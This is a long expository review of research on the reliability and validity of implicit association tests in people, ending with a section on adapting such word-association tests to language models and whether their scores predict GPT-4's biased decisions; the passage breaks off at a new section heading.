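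Averaging a person's scores over several tests makes the result more reliable. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai, in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, gave 960 people several IATs each and found that half of the variance in scores reflected differences between individuals. Averaging each person's scores roughly doubled the variance they shared with self-reports. That is about the most averaging could achieve, because removing all the noise from a score that is half noise doubles the variance it can explain. In theory, averaging four tests would raise a reliability of 0.50 to 0.80, but few studies give people the same test on four different days.

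### The lesson of the Stroop task

A test can also rank people poorly because they hardly differ. Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, argues this by comparing the IAT with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink, because they read the word automatically and have to suppress it. Nearly everyone slows down, and does so again when retested months later. People who are less fluent in the language slow down less, which supports the idea that automatic reading causes the delay.

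Psychologists have long used the size of a person's slowdown to measure self-control, but tasks of this kind often fail to rank people consistently, even when they produce robust effects. Hedge and colleagues (2018) found this when they studied seven such tasks in *The reliability paradox*.

When a task affects everyone to a similar degree, the average effect is easy to demonstrate but people are hard to rank. Suppose a task slows the average person by 100 milliseconds, people's true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and random error adds a standard deviation of 20. The average effect is about four and a half times the standard deviation of the observed scores, so a handful of participants would be enough to demonstrate it. But true differences make up only a fifth of the variance in those scores, so their reliability is 0.20. If the true slowdowns had a standard deviation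 of 40 instead, the reliability would rise to 0.80, but the effect would be only about twice the standard deviation of the scores.

Sripada uses this to separate the conclusion that an effect exists, which depends on the average, from the conclusion that a test can rank individuals, which depends on how much they differ and how precisely the test measures them. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), the philosopher Edouard Machery had criticised indirect measures for poor reliability and weak prediction, among other things. Sripada accepts most of this as a criticism of how the tests rank individuals, but argues that it doesn't show that implicit attitudes are absent. If every White American took 150 milliseconds longer to pair Black faces with good words, the IAT would be useless for ranking them, but something would still be slowing them all down.

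Sripada suspects that the main problem with the IAT is that people's associations differ too little. Most English speakers link "doctor" with "nurse" about equally strongly because they have met the two words together since childhood, and they may have absorbed associations with social groups in the same way. Sripada prefers a different explanation for the Stroop task. Researchers subtract a person's time on easy trials from their time on hard ones, assuming that only the hard trials require self-control. If the easy trials also require some, the subtraction removes part of what the score is meant to measure.

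Similarity between people does not by itself explain the IAT's results well. If people hardly differed, the two halves of a single test would also rank them inconsistently, but the IAT's internal consistency is high. Race scores also vary a good deal. In the online sample of 3.3 million Americans, 35 per cent linked White with good by at most a small margin, or not at all. Sripada's explanation could still work if people's lasting associations are much alike and temporary influences cause many of the differences in their scores on a given day, but someone would then have to identify those influences.

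The Stroop task is sometimes reliable. *On the reliability of behavioral measures of cognitive control* cites correlations between two halves of the task that are often between 0.80 and 0.90. Better design can also help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* found that modified versions of such tasks gave reliable differences between people in under 100 trials each. Sripada's distinction still holds, because a robust average does not guarantee a good ranking of individuals. The average also doesn't show whether the slowdown is caused by an attitude or by something else, such as familiarity.

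### Do scores describe people or places?

In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that IAT scores reflect situations more than individuals. In their "bias of crowds" model, a score depends on how easily a thought comes to mind at that moment, which varies with the person's surroundings. The colour green might make people think of beer around St Patrick's Day but not in October. Each person's score fluctuates, but the average reflects how strongly a place brings the bias to mind. They argued that the model would also explain why young children average about the same scores as adults, since they live in the same places.

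Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment on 18 university campuses. Nine procedures had each reduced students' IAT scores, but the effects had disappeared by a follow-up test. Payne and colleagues found that individual students' scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. This contradicted the original researchers' conclusion that people soon returned to their earlier level of bias.

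Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, replied that ordinary measurement error would produce the same pattern. Suppose each student has a fixed level of bias, the IAT measures it badly, and some campuses happen to have slightly more biased students. Averaging would reduce the noise enough to reveal the differences between campuses, even tiny ones. If campus differences account for only 1 per cent of the variance in scores, and researchers test 250 students on each campus and a fresh 250 later, the two sets of averages will correlate at about 0.72.

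Connor and Evers also found that average scores on Project Implicit were highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The day of the week explained about 0.01 per cent of the variance in individual scores, but the weekday averages had a test–retest correlation of 0.95. They argued that treating stable averages as evidence of where bias resides would lead to the strange conclusion that it resides mainly in weekdays.

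In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) answered that they had always relied on averaging to remove noise. They had claimed that the variance between situations is more reliable and predicts more than the variance between individuals, not that it is larger. When they shuffled students at random into imaginary campuses, the correlation between averages fell to about the level for individuals, so the real campuses must differ in some way. They added that it is reasonable to call a film scary if audiences keep leaving it frightened, even though fear is something individuals feel. They conceded that the weekday pattern might be meaningless, but said it would matter if discrimination followed the same pattern.

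Connor and Evers removed the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones. The campus averages became less stable, which they took as evidence that the stability came from individuals. But some students might score highly because they walk past a Confederate monument every day, and Payne and colleagues point out that removing those students would also remove part of the campus's effect.

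Connor and Evers are right that stable averages do not show that situations cause the bias. The film example assumes what they dispute, because a film that attracted only nervous people would also have a frightened audience. But their own explanation has the same weakness, because the averages would be the same whether biased people gather in certain places or those places make people biased. A better test would follow students who move from one campus to another. If surroundings matter most, their scores should shift toward the new campus's average.

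The averages may be useful whichever side is right. The racial disparity in police shootings is larger in US metropolitan areas with higher average implicit bias, even after researchers adjust for self-reported bias, segregation, violent crime and unemployment. Counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860 also have higher average bias today. These findings are about places and do not show that the officers with the highest scores are the ones who shoot. Payne and colleagues similarly compare their model to radioactive decay, where physicists can predict the overall rate but not which atom will decay next.

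### Can an unstable score be a good measure?

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva give another answer to the retest figures, arguing that an IAT with high internal consistency and low retest reliability may be a good measure of a passing state, such as the thoughts active when a person takes the test. Heart rate is a similar case, because it changes through the day and an accurate monitor will show different numbers at different times.

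IAT scores may be more stable when everyone takes the test with the same relevant context in view, just as heart rate readings are more stable when patients are at rest. In a 2008 study, Tobias Gschwendner and colleagues gave German participants an IAT about German and Turkish faces twice, two weeks apart. The two scores correlated at 0.29 when the screen showed a picture of a garden during the test, and at 0.72 when it showed a mosque, which is more relevant to attitudes toward Turkish people. But this is a single study, and Brownstein and colleagues say it needs replication.

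The comparison with heart rate is imperfect because a doctor can check the monitor by taking the patient's pulse, while psychologists have no independent way to check a person's associations at a given moment. High internal consistency shows that something systematic affected the whole test, but that could be an attitude or the order of the two pairings.

Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) tried to separate the associations from other influences on the score. They analysed six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people had taken the race IAT twice. Their main model uses a person's errors to estimate how strongly associations affected the responses and how well the person could identify the correct key. Estimates of this ability were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two tests. Estimates of the associations, which should reflect attitudes, were less stable, at 0.32 for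 the link between White and good and only 0.10 for the link between Black and bad. Elder and colleagues could not tell whether the associations had changed or the model had measured them badly.

Their data also count against the idea that scores reflect a passing state. If scores follow moods or surroundings, two tests taken minutes apart should agree better than two taken months apart. The gaps in the six datasets ranged from a few minutes to two years, but their length made little difference to how stable the associations were. In the largest dataset, 1,240 people took both tests in a single browser session, and the estimates of their associations correlated at only 0.10 to 0.14. A state could change that quickly, or the first test might affect the second, but a state that lasts only minutes would be little help in predicting what someone does next week.

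Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva accept that implicit measures should predict behaviour poorly after a delay. Gawronski went further in *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’* (2025), written with Corneille. They agree that a measure of a passing state doesn't need to be stable, but note that researchers often use implicit measures to predict later behaviour, which does require stability. Psychologists also have questionnaires designed and validated for measuring passing states, and Corneille and Gawronski know of no evidence that implicit measures are better than these questionnaires at measuring such states.

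## What do implicit measures measure?

Psychologists explain an IAT score in at least four ways. It might reflect an unconscious attitude, an automatic reaction that the person could also report, knowledge of a culture's stereotypes, or the way the person does the sorting task. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, points out that any psychological score can mix several things:

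score = construct + systematic error + random error

Random error largely cancels out when researchers average enough scores, but systematic error does not. If a habit unrelated to racial attitudes speeds up one pairing for nearly everyone, the average score of a million participants will be very precise but will still include the effect of that habit.

The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that scores reveal unconscious attitudes. The other three explanations are harder to separate.

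### The meanings of "implicit"

Evaluative priming grew out of the idea that an attitude can come to mind automatically, whether or not the person is aware of it. The IAT grew out of research on implicit memory, in which past experiences affect what people do even though they don't remember them. Its inventors therefore tended to describe it as a test of the unconscious. In 2013 Banaji and Greenwald called it "the clearest window now available" into a part of the mind that can't be examined by asking people questions.

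By 2020 an article they had co-written said only that IATs measure the strength of associations among concepts. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, compares this to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but doesn't show how well the thermometer measures temperature. The older claim has not disappeared. In their 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai wrote that research had established that attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness" guide behaviour.

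Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022), go through the things that "implicit" could mean as a description of a test, and find a problem with each:

| Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|
| Unconscious: people don't know that race is affecting their responses | Most people who take an IAT notice that one pairing is harder |
| Indirect: the researcher doesn't ask about the attitude | Many other tests are indirect, and nobody calls them implicit |
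| Associative: the score reflects simple links between ideas | Scores also reflect beliefs about how the ideas relate |
| Automatic: the attitude affects responses without intention or control | "Automatic" covers several properties that need not occur together |

A person might associate aspirin with headaches because the two often occur together, or might believe that aspirin relieves headaches. If implicit measures were purely associative and detected only the first, aspirin should get a worse score because of its connection with pain. In experiments, though, scores tend to depend on whether one thing starts or stops another, and not just on how often the two appear together.

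Defining "implicit" as "automatic" is a problem because people can be well aware of reactions they can't control, such as blushing. Gawronski and colleagues reproduce a list of 21 implicit measures and conclude that, in practice, a test counts as implicit if researchers have called it implicit in the past.

### Can people predict their own scores?

IAT scores correlate only weakly with self-reports. This is the usual argument for unconscious attitudes, since people can't report an attitude they don't know about, but a weak correlation can have other causes. The test may be noisy, or the two measures may be about different things, as when a questionnaire about policies is compared with an IAT about faces. People may also know about their reactions and prefer not to report them. Several studies have found that implicit measures and self-reports agree quite well among people who are not very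 motivated to control prejudice, and hardly at all among people who are.

A more direct method is to ask people to predict their scores, as Adam Hahn and colleagues did in a series of studies in 2014. Participants predicted their results on several IATs, covering attitudes toward Black, Asian and Latino people, celebrities and children, and then took the tests. The median correlation between a person's predictions and their scores was about 0.65. Accuracy depended little on whether participants had taken an IAT before, how much the researchers explained about it, or whether the instructions described it as a test of true beliefs or of cultural associations.

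Participants' predictions about themselves matched their IAT scores better than their predictions about people in general did, which suggests they weren't relying only on knowing which groups most people prefer. Their answers to ordinary attitude questions still correlated only weakly with the IAT, as is usual. They seem to have known something about their reactions that they didn't report on the questionnaire.

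The 0.65 describes only the pattern of scores within each person. Suppose two people both predict that their bias will be lowest on the first of three tests and highest on the third. One scores 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both predicted their own pattern perfectly, but they could have done so without knowing which of them is more biased. The studies are good evidence that people have access to the reactions behind their scores, but weaker evidence that they know how strong those reactions are compared with other people's.

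Many visitors to Project Implicit are surprised by their results. Gawronski argues that the surprise may come from the website's wording, though some researchers have taken it as a sign that the test reveals something hidden. Hahn's participants used labels such as "slightly" differently from the website, so a person could expect roughly the right score and still be surprised to see it called a moderate preference.

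People might instead be unaware of where a reaction comes from or what it does. Unawareness of the origin isn't specific to implicit measures, since people often can't explain why they like things they freely say they like. Unawareness of the effects is a more promising way to distinguish them. In a 2003 experiment, Gawronski and colleagues asked people to interpret ambiguous behaviour by members of their own group and another group. People with higher IAT scores judged the other group's behaviour more harshly relative to their own group's, even if they were highly motivated to avoid prejudice. Questionnaire scores did not predict these judgements. But the IAT measured reactions to faces, while the questionnaire covered cultural differences and relations between groups, and this difference in subject matter could explain why only the IAT predicted the judgements. Gawronski now considers the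 evidence for unconscious effects rather weak.

### A person's attitude or a culture's stereotype?

In 2001 Andrew Karpinski and James Hilton argued that IAT scores reflect the culture around a person much more than the person's own beliefs. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell later made a similar point by comparing the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson with the conservative senator Jesse Helms, who disagreed profoundly about race but knew the same stereotypes. Tetlock and Mitchell said that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect the two men's reaction times to differ.

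Jost (2019) answers in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* that people like these do get different scores. On average, Black liberals show no implicit preference and White conservatives show a strong one for White people, a gap of 1.31 standard deviations. Mere knowledge of widely known stereotypes would not produce such a gap. But the two groups differ in race as well as politics, so some of the gap could come from people's greater familiarity with their own group.

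Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen tested the cultural explanation in 2008 by asking people both for their own attitudes and for what people in their culture think. IAT scores correlated more strongly with people's own attitudes. This counts against the idea that scores reflect only cultural knowledge, although people may be poor judges of what they have learned from their culture.

Jost thinks the question poses a false choice between cultural and personal attitudes, because people get many of their attitudes from their culture. Mahzarin Banaji once asked whether anyone would deny that an Indian person's love of spicy pickles is a genuine attitude just because it has a cultural source. The example shows that an attitude can be both cultural and personal, but the critics are worried about associations that people don't endorse. A historian who has read thousands of pages of racist propaganda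 may connect Black faces with insults very quickly and still find the insults repellent. Unlike a love of pickles, which leads a person to eat them, this association may never influence the historian's actions.

Some results fit both explanations. Between 40 and 50 per cent of people in disadvantaged groups show an implicit preference for the advantaged group, often while saying they prefer their own. Jost sees this as evidence that people absorb the social order into their attitudes, but a critic could say that they have only learned what society thinks of them. Jost also cites field studies in which Black and Latino taxi passengers tipped White drivers better than Black and Latino drivers. These studies show that people can discriminate against their own group, but not that IAT scores identify who will.

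### Skill and shortcuts

A person's score also depends on how they handle the task. When Black faces and good words share a key, many people have to keep switching between a rule for faces and a rule for words. Someone who switches slowly may get a high score even if their associations are weak.

When White faces and good words share a key, participants may be able to use a shortcut that psychologists call recoding. If both seem more familiar to a participant, they can press one key for anything familiar and the other for anything unfamiliar. They will then be fast because of familiarity rather than a liking for White people. Psychologists have designed a "recoding-free" IAT to discourage such shortcuts.

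Researchers can use statistical models to try to separate associations from skill. In an analysis of the repeated race IATs described in the previous section using such a model, skill at identifying the correct key was more stable than the associations. Some of the apparent stability of people's attitudes may therefore come from this skill.

If the models succeed in isolating racial bias, their estimates from different tasks should agree. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) compared the IAT with two tasks about racial threat. In the weapon identification task, people see a face and then decide whether an object is a gun or something harmless. In the first-person shooter task, they decide whether to shoot someone who may be armed. The bias estimates from these two tasks correlated moderately with each other but not with those from the IAT. Laukenmann and Calanchini conclude that each task reflects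 a specific aspect of racial threat stereotypes. The estimates may also disagree because they are too noisy. In either case, a score on one task is a poor guide to "racial bias" in general.

### What does a score of zero mean?

A D score of zero means that a person was equally fast under both pairings. It does not show that the person has neutral associations or treats Black and White people alike.

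Blanton and Jaccard, in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* (2006), call a scale arbitrary if nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying attribute. An arbitrary scale often does no harm in research. For example, adding 0.3 to everyone's D score would leave every correlation unchanged. But it would greatly change how many people appeared biased and the feedback each test-taker got from a website.

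One way to give the scale a meaning is to compare it with behaviour. *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice*, the 2015 paper in which Blanton and colleagues argued for a higher neutral point, used data from published studies to find the IAT scores of people who treat two groups equally. Suppose researchers measure how much better each participant treats a White partner than a Black one, and the results fit this line:

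difference in treatment = 0.25 × D − 0.10

The difference is zero when D is 0.4. Someone with a D of 0.2 would usually count as slightly favouring White people, but the line predicts slightly better treatment for the Black partner. Blanton and colleagues found this kind of pattern, in which people who behaved neutrally tended to have positive scores.

The neutral score depends on the behaviour as well as the test. Suppose the same people are in a hurry and treat the White partner 0.10 better than before. The line becomes 0.25 × D, and the neutral score falls from 0.4 to 0. When the IAT predicts behaviour weakly, the line is shallow, so small changes in average behaviour move the neutral score a long way.

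People may also have an automatic preference but correct for it, and so behave neutrally without having neutral associations. Greenwald and colleagues used correlations among related IATs to defend zero as the score that indicates neutral associations. Both sides could therefore be right, because one is looking for the score that indicates neutral associations and the other for the score that goes with neutral behaviour.

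Jost accepts that the IAT may have no precise zero point, and notes that the line between normal and high blood pressure is also a convention. But doctors can justify that line with records of how many people at each level later had strokes or heart attacks. To justify the label "strong preference" in the same way, researchers would need to know, for example, how much less often recruiters with such scores call back Black applicants.

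Such a check might make the labels look less impressive. If D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and correlate with behaviour at 0.10, a person who scores half a point higher than another will discriminate only an eighth of a standard deviation more on average. Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback* objects that words such as "slight", "moderate" and "strong" make the results look like a diagnosis.

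### Shared method variance

Psychologists often check a test by seeing whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing. But two tests can agree because they share a flaw. Replication Index, the blog of the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, gives the example of two thermometers in direct sunlight, which will agree better with each other than with a more accurate one in the shade. The sun's effect on both readings is an example of shared method variance.

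In December 2025 Schimmack applied this argument to data from the adversarial collaboration that Axt and colleagues published in 2026. Two of the four tests behind the collaboration's implicit attitude factor were IATs. According to Replication Index, the factor accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in the affect misattribution procedure and less than 1 per cent in evaluative priming. The factor therefore depended mainly on what the two IATs shared.

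Suppose that an attitude accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in each of two IATs, and skill at sorting accounts for another 40 per cent. The two tests will correlate at 0.50. A model that ignores the skill will treat all of this agreement as attitude, and will make the tests look five times as valid as they are. It will also underestimate how strongly the attitude correlates with self-reports. If the real correlation is 0.90, the model will put it at only about 0.40, because what it treats as attitude is a mixture of attitude and skill.

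The real data show signs of this problem. The affect misattribution procedure predicted the four behavioural tasks about as well as the race IAT did. If the IATs were much better measures of the attitude, they should also have predicted discrimination better.

The collaborators' model put the correlation between the implicit and self-report factors at 0.41. When Schimmack assumed that the race IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the estimate rose to 0.74, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.92. In another of Schimmack's models it was about 0.8. If both factors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 80 per cent of people who are above average on one are above average on the other. (The blog post gives 90 per cent, which is too high.)

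Schimmack's case against a largely separate implicit attitude is persuasive, but it too depends on an assumption. The affect misattribution procedure may predict behaviour as well as the IAT does for reasons unrelated to automatic attitudes. For example, both that procedure and some behavioural tasks give people time to choose their answers deliberately. The confidence interval also excludes 1, so even in this model the two factors are not identical.

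The collaborators' assumption is harder to defend. They allowed two similar questionnaires to correlate for reasons other than the attitude, but did not allow this for the two IATs. When Schimmack tried to allow it in their model, the data could no longer determine a unique answer. More participants would not solve this. Researchers would need several good indirect measures that work in different ways, and at present the ones that differ most from the IAT barely correlate with it.

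In Replication Index's *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026), Schimmack reports sending Axt the reanalysis in December and getting no response.

### Do the problems undermine the idea of implicit attitudes?

Machery argued in 2021 that the problems with validity, reliability, prediction and causation together cast doubt on the whole construct. Spaulding, in *Assessing the Implicit Bias Research Programme*, summarises the charge as four questions that psychologists had not settled in 30 years:

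- Do indirect tests measure a separate kind of attitude?
- Why do they correlate so weakly with one another?
- Do they predict behaviour in the real world?
- Does whatever they measure cause anything?

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva concede much of this in their reply. They agree that the attitudes behind the scores are not unconscious and that there is no good evidence for a separate set of implicit attitudes. In their view, the same thoughts and feelings affect both kinds of test, but an implicit measure records how people respond with little intention or reflection, while a questionnaire gives them time to think. They therefore see Machery's anomalies as a problem only for theories that treat the IAT as a pure measure of a stable, unconscious trait. They compare giving up on implicit measures because of these anomalies to throwing out screwdrivers because they can't drive nails.

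They also answer the finding that changing people's scores doesn't change their behaviour. An IAT response is a kind of behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to cause other behaviour. Flu causes both coughing and fever, but cough medicine doesn't lower a fever. If test scores and discrimination are both symptoms of an attitude, the failed experiments don't rule out the attitude as a cause, but changing scores can't show that it is one either. Showing that would take an experiment that changed the attitude itself and found that both scores and behaviour changed as a result.

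Their other main defence is that scores depend on context, so tests should agree with each other, and with behaviour, only when the circumstances match. In a 2022 rejoinder, Machery objected that "context" is vague enough to explain away any result. The defence also implies that the tests are less useful, because hardly any everyday situation resembles an IAT.

Spaulding calls this the most pressing worry about the research but doesn't think it is fatal. Evolutionary biologists still disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, individuals or groups, but nobody concludes that their field has failed. Spaulding judges theories of implicit bias by whether they make new predictions, and they do, for example about when two tests should agree. Such predictions would answer Machery best if researchers specified the relevant context before seeing the results.

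Jost also defends the IAT as a measure that ought to respond to context. Jost argues that it is unfair to judge it like an IQ test or a measurement of height, and that many IATs are at least as stable as home blood pressure readings. In one study that built the context into the test, problem drinkers took an IAT about approaching alcohol with a glass of beer in front of them. Their scores correlated at 0.41 with the pleasure they expected from the beer, 0.30 with their urge to drink it and 0.34 with recent binge drinking. These correlations are respectable, but the participants reported all three outcomes themselves, so the study doesn't show that the test detects something people cannot report.

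Long-term data count against the argument from context. Schimmack cites a study of more than 3,000 medical students who took a race IAT and rated their feelings toward racial groups three times over six years. IAT scores from the first and last occasions agreed as well as scores from occasions closer together. IAT scores agreed only slightly better with ratings from the same occasion than with ratings from different occasions. If both measures drew on the thoughts about race active that day, the difference should have been larger. The part of an IAT score that changes between occasions may therefore have little to do with racial attitudes. Another possibility is that a general rating of feelings misses passing reactions.

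### Separating implicit bias from the tests

Gawronski and colleagues propose that psychologists stop treating a score on an implicit measure as implicit bias. They would reserve the term for cases in which people don't realise that someone's race, gender or other social category affects how they respond to that person. For example, someone might call the police about a Black man waiting for a friend in a coffee shop, when they would have ignored a White man doing the same. This is implicit bias if the caller doesn't know that race affected the decision. A slow response on an IAT usually doesn't qualify, because people notice it.

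Their definition also avoids a circular explanation. If psychologists infer implicit bias from discrimination, they cannot then use the bias to explain the discrimination.

To find implicit bias in this sense, researchers would first run an experiment in which only the social category varies, such as one with matched job applications. They would then have to show that the decision-makers were unaware of the category's effect. A denial is not enough, since people may hide what they know. Gawronski and colleagues suggest studying people who are strongly motivated to avoid bias and able to control their responses. If these people still discriminate, they most likely don't know they are doing it. But this approach requires a trustworthy measure of motivation, and people may exaggerate how much they want to be fair.

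An IAT could still be useful if it predicted unconscious discrimination in particular. But the 2019 review by Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit measures predicted behaviour about equally well whether or not people were likely to be aware of the bias.

Corneille and Béna (2022), in *The "Implicit Bias" Wording Is a Relic*, welcome the separation but would also drop the word "implicit". They prefer "unconscious social categorization effect", a clumsy term that specifies what researchers have to demonstrate. Under either name, the finding that 65 per cent of online volunteers linked White with good is no longer an estimate of how many people discriminate without knowing it.

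## Do word-association tests on language models predict their decisions?

Word-association tests can predict a language model's decisions when the decisions closely resemble the test, but there is little evidence that they predict other decisions. The best positive result comes from a single model that took the test and made the decisions in the same conversation. The largest comparison between models was too small to show whether test scores predict decisions. Scores also vary a lot with a model's settings.

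### The first tests used word embeddings

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the IAT to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns the lists from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers treat the lists as vectors and compare two of them by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

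Suppose a researcher wants to know whether flowers are more closely linked with pleasant things than insects are. In the Word Embedding Association Test, the researcher first calculates a score for each flower and each insect:

s = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

The next step is to compare the two groups:

effect size = (average s of flowers − average s of insects) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects

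If flowers average 0.15, insects average −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.12, the effect size is 0.20 ÷ 0.12, or about 1.7. Like the D score, it stays between −2 and 2. Replacing the flowers and insects with White and Black names gives a version of the race IAT. Caliskan and colleagues found that embeddings contained many of the biases that people show on the IAT.

Later researchers checked whether these scores matched bias in applications, such as programs that answer questions or write text. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) reports that the two often did not correlate, which led some researchers to doubt that measuring bias in embeddings was worthwhile. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, think mismatches between the association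 tests and the applications hid the relationship. Defenders of the IAT have explained its weak correlations with behaviour in the same way.

Researchers also can't run embedding tests on many commercial models, because the companies keep the embeddings private. Bai and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only a prompt and a reply.

### The LLM Word Association Test

The prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about family and work. It asks the model to write one of the names after each word. The researcher then counts the pairings:

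bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every pairing goes against the stereotype.

In one trial, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, such as literature and music, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, such as physics and engineering. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

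The score can be calculated in two ways, which give different results when the two names get different numbers of words. Suppose Julia gets three of seven wedding words and one of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest. Dividing by the number of words each name received gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. Dividing by the seven words in each category gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Bai and colleagues' formula uses the first method, but their worked example uses the second. Later studies have used both, so small differences between their scores may come only from the choice of method.

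Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had seemed fair on direct questions, correctly choosing "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time when a question about two people was too ambiguous to answer. But on the word-association test, the models as a group showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found a similar gap in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

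Bai and colleagues ran a pilot in the winter of 2023–24 and a larger round the following spring. Their appendix gives separate scores for each stereotype:

| Test | GPT-4, pilot | GPT-4, larger round | Average of the models, larger round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with good and bad words | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.705 |
| Dark and light skin with good and bad words | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.781 |
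| Black and White family names with good and bad words | 0.321 | −0.003 | −0.027 |
| Hispanic and White family names with good and bad words | 0.892 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Men and women with work and family | 0.545 | 0.762 | 0.357 |

Racial bias scores were highest for colour words, and in the larger round they fell almost to zero when the prompts used family names. "Black" and "dark" often describe moods, humour and periods of history, so a model could pair them with "tragic" without linking Black people with tragedy. The scores for colour words may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats people.

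Some scores also changed sharply between rounds. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.867 to 0.916 in the pilot but was almost exactly zero in the second round. Across all 21 stereotypes, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.58 between GPT-4's scores in the two rounds. (It is 0.74 without Arab names, for which the score went from 0.56 to −1.) The IAT has a similar problem with people, whose scores are consistent within a session but change between sessions. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between rounds, or the score may depend on details of the prompts. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that when a model's answers change across equivalent prompts, a test is probably measuring quirks of the wording rather than a psychological attribute.

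### Predicting GPT-4's decisions

To see whether the associations matter, Bai and colleagues designed a set of decisions to match the word test. In one, the model writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, a married couple running two workshops, and then suggests which of them should lead the workshop on weddings and which the one on management. A decision counts as 1 if it follows the stereotype and 0 if it reverses it, so an unbiased model would average 0.5. The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker than on the word test.

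Bai and colleagues then checked whether association scores predicted the decisions, mainly in GPT-4. They used a single prompt to have it sort the words, then write the profiles, then make the decision. In their appendix, the association score correlated with the decision at 0.35 across 617 responses, compared with 0.19 for a score based on embeddings. When they averaged the responses for each stereotype, the correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.47.

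They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a biased decision change with the association score. Each additional point multiplied the odds by 2.68. The regression predicts a biased decision 61 per cent of the time when the score is 0, and 81 per cent of the time when it is 1.

A correlation of 0.35 is much higher than the average of 0.10 between implicit measures and behaviour in people, but GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so its sorted list was still there when it made the decision. After "wedding – Julia", the likely continuation is that Julia leads the wedding workshop. The correlation may therefore show that GPT-4 is consistent within a conversation, not that it has a lasting disposition to favour some people over others. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that they could match each decision to its own association score. Running the tasks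 in separate conversations would have shown whether GPT-4 makes its most biased decisions on the topics where its associations are strongest.

Some of the decisions also closely resemble word-association tests. In the race version, the model writes about a Black child and a White child in a drawing competition, and suggests which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decisions mirror the word test and may not represent real situations well. Some of the agreement between the word test and the decisions probably comes from shared method variance, as with the two IATs that Replication Index criticised.

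Hiring decisions matched the word-test results less closely. Bai and colleagues asked the models to recommend one candidate for a high-status job, such as executive, and another for a low-status job, such as secretary. These decisions showed the strongest racial bias in the study, and White names tended to get the high-status jobs. Yet in the larger round, the average association scores for Black, Hispanic and Asian family names were all within about 0.03 of zero, so someone using those scores to look for discrimination would have missed this bias.

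The word test may have predicted the hiring decisions poorly because it paired names with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the hiring task was about status. A list that included "executive" and "secretary" might have done better. But to choose such words, researchers would already need to know which decisions to worry about, and they could then test those decisions directly. This weakens Bai and colleagues' suggestion that the test could give the first sign of problems nobody has thought to look for.

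Larger models had higher association scores, but their decisions were not consistently more biased. If associations were the main cause of the decisions, bias in the decisions should have risen with the scores.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) provides some further evidence of a link with hiring. It used the same association score to compare writers of dialect and standard German. According to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), the German study found that the associations also affected simulated hiring decisions. The associations were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it.

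The size of the bias also depends on how researchers present the decision. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it approved of women studying science 91 per cent of the time and humanities 100 per cent of the time. The gap was much larger when it had to give one subject to a woman and the other to a man. Employers often compare candidates, so the forced choice has some relevance, but it will exaggerate bias where a model assesses each person separately.

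### Do models that link altruism with good things act altruistically?
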